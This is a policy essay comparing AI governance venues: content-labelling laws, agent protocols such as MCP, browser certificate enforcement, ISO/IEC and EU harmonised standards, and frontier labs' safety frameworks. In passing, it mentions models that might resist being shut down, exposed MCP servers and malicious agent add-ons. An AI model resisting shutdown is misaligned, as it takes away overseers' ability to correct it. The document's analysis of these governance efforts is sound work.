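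California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector. The act does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A 2025 amendment delayed the start to 2 August 2026 and extended the act to large online platforms. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must show users any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and may not knowingly remove it.

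| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators must mark | Yes, including text | Yes, including text | Yes, except text |
| Platforms must show labels | Not directly | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Required format | None; the code in effect points to C2PA plus a watermark | A mandatory national standard | Any widely accepted industry standard |
| Status in December 2026 | Fully in force since 2 December | In force since September 2025 | In force for generators since August |

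California's rule for platforms is the most direct test so far of whether a law can make up for the weaknesses of a voluntary format. C2PA's members already have the software to keep credentials intact, and from January the large platforms among them will break the law if they knowingly strip credentials. None of the three laws does much about people who run an open model on their own computer and remove the code that marks its output.

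### Agent protocols

Formats for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, spread much faster than content labels. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, and any AI application that supports the protocol can list and call them. With a shared format, connecting 10 applications to 20 tools takes 30 pieces of software, one for each application and tool, instead of 200 separate connectors. OpenAI adopted its rival's protocol within five months, and Google and Microsoft followed. They did so voluntarily because each gained access to everyone else's tools.

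In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it, and its members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. This moved control of MCP from one company to a group, at about the time that control of schema.org moved the other way. Competitors are more willing to build on a protocol that a rival can't withdraw or rewrite at will. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects but leaves technical decisions to MCP's maintainers.

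Other venues are working on related problems. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation too. An IETF working group is developing a way for bots to prove their identity to websites with a digital signature. Browser engineers have proposed a way for web pages to offer tools directly to agents, though they brought it to a W3C community group, which can't issue W3C standards. The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, and its guidance will be voluntary. Most of these efforts could be used together, so they compete mainly for engineers' time and for influence over identity and security, which they all have to address.

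Security is the part of an agent protocol that is not self-enforcing, as MCP's specification acknowledges. The specification uses the IETF's convention, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY a free choice. In the November 2025 version, the system for controlling who may use a server is optional, which is reasonable because a server that runs only on its owner's laptop may not need a login. A web server that adopts the system must follow strict rules, such as rejecting access tokens issued for a different server. The specification only recommends, with a SHOULD, that a human be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool.

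Nobody has to check even the mandatory parts before a server goes online. MCP's official registry verifies that a publisher controls the name it uses, but leaves security scanning to others. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them revealed their list of tools without requiring a login. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports similar problems with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Users had left more than 135,000 installations publicly reachable, and attackers had placed 1,184 malicious add-ons in its public library. Ruan concludes that the field has built technical infrastructure with almost no active governance. His judgement relies on a sociological checklist that few engineers would accept, but the incidents he collects support it.

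Anthropic and OpenAI review servers before listing them in their own directories. This review is the closest thing the field has to gatekeeping, but users can usually still connect an unlisted server.

### A consortium that can punish its members

The CA/Browser Forum has no more legal power than C2PA, yet companies have lost whole businesses for breaking its rules. It brings together browser makers and certificate authorities, which vouch that a website belongs to the domain name in the address bar. An authority that vouches for the wrong party could help a criminal impersonate a bank. Since 2012 the forum's Baseline Requirements have set out how authorities must check applicants and how quickly they must revoke faulty certificates.

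Each browser maker decides which certificate authorities its software trusts. If Chrome stops trusting an authority, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a full-page security warning, so the authority's customers leave. Violations are also easy to detect by comparison with AI rules. Authorities undergo yearly audits, and Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs since 2018, so anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not have been issued.

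In March 2017, Google's engineers accused Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Google still removed trust in Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

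Entrust's errors were less alarming. It had issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link, and in 2024 it declined to revoke them within the five days the rules allow. No attacker had exploited the mistake. Google nonetheless announced in June that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

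The forum's votes matter less than the browsers' power to decide which certificates they trust. A proposal needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers' to pass. In 2019 every browser maker that voted supported limiting certificates to about 13 months, but most authorities voted against it. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer certificates from September 2020, other browsers did the same, and the forum added the limit to its rules. When Apple later proposed cutting the maximum to 47 days by 2029, no authority voted against it.

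C2PA has a list of trusted signers and can remove one, but removal does the signer little harm. Browsers can warn people about any site without a valid certificate because honest sites can get one free in minutes, but a social network that put a warning on every photo without credentials would flag nearly all the honest ones. That could change if most phones signed their pictures by default. Makers of AI applications are better able to enforce rules for agent protocols. Only a few companies make the applications that most people use, and they could refuse to connect to any remote server that lacks a login. Each may fear losing users to a less strict rival, as a browser maker would if a site still worked in other browsers, so a joint deadline would help.

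Gatekeepers of this kind answer to very few people. Google issues website certificates, and its Chrome team decides which competing issuers to trust. The EU has objected to leaving that power entirely to browser makers, and a 2024 regulation requires them to recognise certificates from authorities that EU governments have approved. Hundreds of security researchers warned that this would make it harder for browsers to remove an authority that misbehaved. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify regulators and justify the measures.

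## ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies

ISO and IEC standards gain force when customers demand a certificate or when governments build the standards into law, because the two bodies cannot shut a company out the way a browser maker can. The EU has relied on the legal route for AI more than anyone else. It passed binding duties for high-risk AI systems and left much of the detail to a standards committee. When the committee ran late, the EU postponed the duties.

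### How the ISO/IEC committee works

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in JTC 1/SC 42, subcommittee 42 of their joint committee on information technology. In November 2025, SC 42 had 51 participating countries, 26 observers and 82 standards published or under way, according to *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026). A company cannot join SC 42 directly, but it can join a national body, such as BSI in Britain, which may send the company's employees as experts. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies.

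A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** Two thirds of the participating countries that vote must support the project, and at least five must name experts to work on it.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write a text in a working group, where they speak for themselves and not for their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment, and the committee revises the text until its leaders see consensus.
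4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote over 12 weeks, and the draft has to pass both of the tests described earlier.
5. **Final vote.** National bodies have eight weeks to vote yes or no. The committee can skip this stage if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

The whole process usually takes about three years. By the time countries vote, the experts have settled most of the wording, so it matters who they are. *Bias baked in*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups.

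In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an auditor can certify a company only against requirements. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and its European counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often limited SC 42's standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

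SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and does contain requirements. They concern a company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work. A company that adopts the standard must:

- decide which of its activities the system covers, and adopt an AI policy
- set its own criteria for acceptable risk and assess its AI against them
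- assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society
- go through 38 controls in an annex, on matters such as data quality and incident reports, and justify each one it leaves out
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures

A company seeking certification hires a certification firm, because ISO does not certify anyone. The firm's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and check a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year. If the company's policy says that a named manager must approve each release, the auditors look for that manager's approval, but they do not test the model themselves.

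Suppose two developers each test whether their chatbot refuses requests for help with making poisons. Developer A releases a model if it refuses at least 85% of the test requests, while developer B requires 99.9%. Both meet their own rule and file the paperwork. If people then send each chatbot 10,000 such requests, A's could answer 1,500 and B's could answer 10. Auditors could certify both companies. They might question A's threshold if it contradicts A's own assessment of the possible harm, but the standard sets no minimum refusal rate.

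An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover only part of a company, and a model released a month after an audit may get no outside review until the next one. Still, a customer learns from the certificate that the company has somebody responsible for AI risk and keeps records, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong after an accident. Roberts and Ziosi name ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the few AI standards that companies have begun to use, with Anthropic and Infosys among the adopters.

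### Why trade law favours international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives ISO and the IEC an advantage over other venues. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. If a government's rule follows an international standard for a purpose such as safety, WTO judges presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

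Peru won a WTO case against the EU in 2002 over the name "sardines". EU rules reserved the name for one species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for related fish with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". The judges held that the EU should have based its rule on the standard. A country whose AI law departs from ISO/IEC standards could in theory face a similar complaint.

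The threat is modest in practice. Roberts and Ziosi describe the exceptions as broad and note that national rules differ anyway. The agreement covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI that companies sell as an online service.

Which bodies count as international matters more for choosing a venue. In a 2012 WTO dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the judges decided that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members, and that one that new countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. ISO and the IEC easily meet this test, but a consortium of companies would probably fail it.

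Europe has gone further than the WTO requires. CEN's agreement with ISO and CENELEC's agreement with the IEC give priority to international work as long as it meets Europe's legal and market needs. According to CEN and CENELEC figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards in 2023. A company that gets its preferred wording into an ISO/IEC standard may therefore not have to argue for it again in Europe.

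### How Microsoft got its file format through

Microsoft worked hard to get an ISO/IEC label for its Office file format. In 2005 Massachusetts decided that its state offices should save documents in open formats. The next year OpenDocument, a rival format developed by the OASIS consortium, became an ISO/IEC standard. Governments that wanted an international standard now had a reason to avoid Microsoft's products.

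Microsoft belonged to OASIS and could have worked on OpenDocument there, but it took its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva. Ecma had the right to send finished standards to the joint ISO/IEC committee for a "fast-track" ballot, which skips the drafting stages. Ecma approved the format in December 2006 and submitted more than 6,000 pages.

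| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | At least two thirds | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Votes against, all countries | At most a quarter | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The format failed both tests at first. The procedure then let countries change their votes after a meeting on their objections. At that meeting, in Geneva in February 2008, delegates had five days to deal with about 1,000 separate comments, and they settled most of them in a single block vote without discussion. Enough countries switched their votes for the format to pass.

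Much of the contest took place inside national bodies. In Sweden, many of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee just before it voted, and a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for doing so. Microsoft called the offer a mistake, and the Swedish institute cancelled the result and abstained. Norway's institute voted yes in 2008 although most of its committee opposed the format, and 13 of the 23 members later resigned. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals.

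Microsoft was forum shopping inside a single system. It had the text drafted in a friendly venue and then took it to one whose approval governments trusted. ISO's voting rules stopped the format once, but Microsoft had staff and partners in dozens of countries and could try again, one national committee at a time. Office users got little from the result for years, because Microsoft's programs could not save files in the strict version of the approved standard until Office 2013.

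### The EU's request

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the makers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but the Act sets few measurable limits for these duties.

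In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on those four subjects and six more: transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is how a maker proves that it complies. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

JTC 21's experts write a draft, which goes to a public enquiry and normally to a formal vote of the national bodies. The Commission then compares the text with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. Before that, a company has to make its own case that it complies, without knowing for certain what an inspector would accept.

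Harmonised standards matter more to makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, who can assess their own products if they follow the standards but must pay an outside assessor if none exist. Makers of most other high-risk systems can assess themselves either way.

The Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models, for which it relies on a code of practice.

### A dispute over risk and two missed deadlines

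A management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was already available to JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it for the Act's quality management duty. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also an editor of the European project. Opponents argued that a general management standard could not prove that a product met the Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, until the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required.

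The European Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, in part because it uses "risk" differently from the AI Act. Under the ISO/IEC approach, a risk is an effect on the organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the ISO/IEC meaning could weigh a hiring tool's harm to applicants against the money the tool saves.

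CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and gave them until August, a deadline they also missed (Marcelin, 2026, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, European Parliamentary Research Service).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' governing boards took in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups that had been writing them would get the results for information and final comments. A draft that then did well in its public enquiry could become a standard without a formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry's comments in the next edition. The boards called the measures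 exceptional and temporary.

This was a serious departure from normal practice. People who objected to a draft during its enquiry would get an answer only after companies had begun to rely on the text. But every draft would still go to the working groups and the public, and the alternative was to have no standards when the duties began.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties to wait for the standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the duties for listed uses would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for products would begin 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

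Reactions to the proposed delay largely matched each group's interests. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two outer limits. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Before the proposal came out, trade unions and campaign groups had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act.

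The final law uses CCIA Europe's dates. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law keeps the duties but narrows them slightly. AI that only assists a product's user no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone, and AI in machinery must meet only the machinery sector's safety rules.

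Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the standards than the Commission's version does. If duties begin when standards are ready, any company on the committee that dislikes the duties gains from delaying the standards. With a fixed date, a company that stalls the committee leaves itself without a standard to follow when the duties begin. This works only if companies believe the date will hold, which they may doubt because August 2026 was also a fixed date.

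### Which standards exist

One harmonised standard exists, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. On 21 October the others were still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their positions in July:

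| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public enquiry until 16 July |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry over; committee working through comments |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public enquiry expected in September |
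| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Public enquiry expected in September |

An enquiry usually lasts about three months, so the bias and data drafts will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 target. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, so a company that follows it still has to prove by its own means that, for example, its training data are suitable.

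### Why the standards were late

In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, an unusually large and varied committee, and the Commission's request for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also points out that Europe has been late with standards for much simpler things. The revision of its cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of wireless devices spent years without harmonised standards for their cybersecurity duties, so nearly all of them had to plan for outside assessors.

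The difficulty of the subject partly explains the pattern. Quality management, which is mostly about procedures, came first, and bias and data quality are among the last. But work on quality management lost a year to the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, so companies' interests and the committee's need for consensus also played a part.

The emergency measures were a rough test of whether the consensus process was the problem. Within nine months of the boards' decision, one standard had passed its vote, one draft had finished its enquiry and four more were under enquiry. Using a smaller group with less need to satisfy everyone probably helped. But political pressure was rising over the same months and the committee had already done most of the drafting, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

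The timetable was the biggest problem. The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act was final, so JTC 21 began writing detail for a law that was still changing. The first deadline was 23 months after the request but only nine months after the Act's publication in July 2024. ISO's new limit for an ordinary project is 36 months. The revised deadline of August 2025 came two months after the revised request. Even without disagreements, the committee would have struggled to write standards on ten new subjects in that time.

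Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large technology companies deliberately delayed the work to keep it at ISO/IEC level. They had no direct evidence, and most companies had little reason to delay. Until late 2025, the duties were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready, and companies would have found it harder to comply without them. Delay would have helped only companies that expected politicians to move the date. Industry's influence is much clearer in the postponement, which its associations openly requested and which the Commission expected to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

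So the venue did cause the delay, mainly because the EU gave standards bodies a job they do slowly, on a timetable they had never met. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in early 2026 that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who sits on JTC 21

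CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was in the room. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who described themselves, or whom others described, as members. It found 143:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
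| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55%. Over half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most European companies had one.

The method misses people who do not advertise their membership, and the group could not confirm every claim. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts on the committee, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000.

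The European Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but the difference may come from how consultants are classed. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its count as independent, its figure for the company share would have fallen to 38%. Consultants do not have to reveal their clients, so outsiders cannot tell which count is fairer. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

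Headcounts probably understate the advantage of large companies. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An official from one national AI committee said about 20 people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. National bodies cast the votes, and at the time of the investigation Microsoft staff regularly led at least three of the delegations. The four European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment get EU money to take part but have no vote.

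The smaller groups still take part in the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, runs the working group on the risk and quality management standards, and the trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the committees' minutes public and ensure a better balance of members.

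The complainant argued that a process that makes law should be as open as other lawmaking, and relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective building stone, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy safety standards, it held that the public therefore has an overriding interest in reading them.

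The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not part of it. It had no record of the experts' affiliations, and it said that releasing drafting documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them.

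CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the same letter. They cited a rule that keeps working documents inside the organisations, and the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a public website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

The Commission has a strong argument about the legal status of drafts. But minutes never become law, so under its argument the public would never learn who proposed a limit that courts and inspectors later use, or why the committee chose it. The question of a conflict-of-interest rule is also easier to settle than the Commission suggests, because CEN and CENELEC could require experts to declare their interests without excluding anyone.

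The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still wanted more openness. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

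### Should engineers decide what discrimination is?

The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. A laboratory can test flammability, and few people dispute that it makes a toy unsafe.

Bias is different because the committee can use statistics to measure a gap between groups but not to decide how large a gap is tolerable. Suppose 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications apply for a job, and a hiring tool shortlists 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The women's rate is 80% of the men's. The tool would meet a standard that requires at least 80%, but to meet one that requires 90% it would have to shortlist 90 women. American guidelines from 1978 use 80% as a rule of thumb for hiring. EU courts have no fixed figure and look at the circumstances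 and the employer's reasons.

A committee can avoid setting a limit on bias by requiring each company to measure bias, choose its own limit and write down the reasons. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standards work for years, warned Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could then complete every step and still sell a system that harms people. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but here the law would also presume that the company complies.

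Lawmakers have reasons to delegate anyway, according to Hennessy and Mügge. They lack the technical knowledge to write such rules and cannot update a statute quickly, but they also want to keep control of politically sensitive choices. The Commission has tried to manage this tension by staying close to the committee. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard after the Official Journal cites it. Hennessy and Mügge think the EU has plenty of ways to steer standards bodies, but that using them heavily could damage the independence that makes the bodies useful.

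The courts are another safeguard, because the presumption of conformity covers the AI Act and not equality law. A woman rejected by the hiring tool could still sue the employer if she found out that the tool treated women differently. That makes delegation less dangerous than some critics suggest, but relying on lawsuits leaves the people with the least information to enforce their own rights.

It would be better for the committee to write the method of measurement, such as which groups to compare and how much data to use, and for lawmakers or regulators to set the limits. The Commission could set them through common specifications, but it would then have to defend a number like 80% in public, which may be one reason it is reluctant to do so.

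### Private standards as the second-best option

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards as a way to govern AI. They concede that standards are voluntary and that industry can capture the process. But they argue that no real institution is perfect, so private standards should be judged against government regulation as it actually works. They think private standards do better on that comparison because the people closest to the technology write them and can revise them quickly, and because the standards work across borders.

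Their argument relies heavily on competition, both between standards and between the venues that set them. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because users preferred its range and speed. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded the W3C because they were tired of the IETF's "endless philosophical rat holes." But when a government picks the wrong standard, everyone is stuck with it.

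This is persuasive for formats such as Wi-Fi, which firms gain by adopting. It is weaker for standards meant to prevent harm, which the market gives firms much less reason to adopt. Competition between venues can also weaken standards if buyers cannot tell a strict certificate from a lax one.

The EU's experience is an imperfect test of Mueller and Yoo's proposal. Their standards would be voluntary, while JTC 21 writes standards with legal effects, and no competing body's standards carry the same benefit. The EU therefore got the slowness of private consensus without the competition that is supposed to make up for it. Still, the record counts against their claim about speed. The first harmonised standard arrived 41 months after the request, while the AI Act took about 38 months to get from the Commission's proposal through Parliament and the member states.

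Roberts and Ziosi argue that ISO and its peers should leave detailed tests to quicker groups, because standards bodies are too slow for "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest language models for bias. They think these bodies' strong reputations and sound procedures suit "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand well.

This fits the evidence better because JTC 21 was trying to do both jobs at once. But time alone does not turn a leading-edge problem into a trailing-edge one. Roberts and Ziosi chose to study fairness partly because it was a relatively mature subject in AI policy, and their interviewees still found it hard to standardise. Researchers have known for decades how to measure a gap in shortlisting rates, yet the bias standard is still one of the last in JTC 21's queue.

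## Safety commitments among AI companies

Standards committees work slowly on new questions, such as when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. For now, the companies that build these models mostly answer that question themselves, in promises to governments and in policies that they write and can change.

### What the companies promised

In May 2024 the UK and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai were among them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to:

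- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework that explains all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

Each company sets its own thresholds. A developer that sets one so high that no model will ever reach it has kept its word.

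The companies also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and has set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information suits a voluntary body, because a lab that learns of a new way to trick models can fix its own. But the forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model, and it has no power like that of the browser makers to shut someone out.

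The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already did several of these things. The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside audits, but none of its layers sets a threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

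### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks take the form "if a model can do this, we must first do that". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a person with only basic training to create a known biological threat. In outline, the process works like this:

1. OpenAI tests how much the model helps with the difficult steps of making such a weapon.
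2. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model.
3. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
4. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

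Safety frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies could add the safeguards and still launch, so neither case tested the promise to withhold a model.

The companies can also amend their frameworks without outside consent. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission.

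### The record so far

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and published its final version six months later. Some of the other eight signatories had little for a framework to cover. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed.

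SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or defined a point at which they would pause development. SaferAI graded only the documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

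An academic study scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the White House in 2023, using only public evidence. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights from theft, although companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

Some companies were also slow to keep their promises. Four developers agreed in November 2023 to open their models to the UK's AI safety institute before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. Later that year, the institute did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

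The frameworks have moved in both directions since:

| Company and date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Its usage rules and other policies could deal with it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The risk would already have changed; it promised to announce any such step and stay more protective than the rival |
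| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and covered models that might resist being shut down | New research on these risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its pledge to stop training alone if its safeguards fell short | Stopping alone would not help while rivals pressed ahead |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own staff | Others need a way to verify what it promises |

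OpenAI also failed to keep a promise outside its framework. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune later reported that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

### Why it is hard to promise to hold back

The two most important changes in the table, OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's reversal, have the same cause. A company does better by releasing a strong model whatever its rivals do, so companies deciding whether to hold back face a dilemma like the one over training on web pages.

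In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American labs also fear losing their lead to China, which no agreement among American companies would bind.

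A promise that depends on what rivals do still has value, because mutual restraint always has that form, but each company must be able to check whether the others are keeping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside each company much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Amodei called this the key step for verification, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else.

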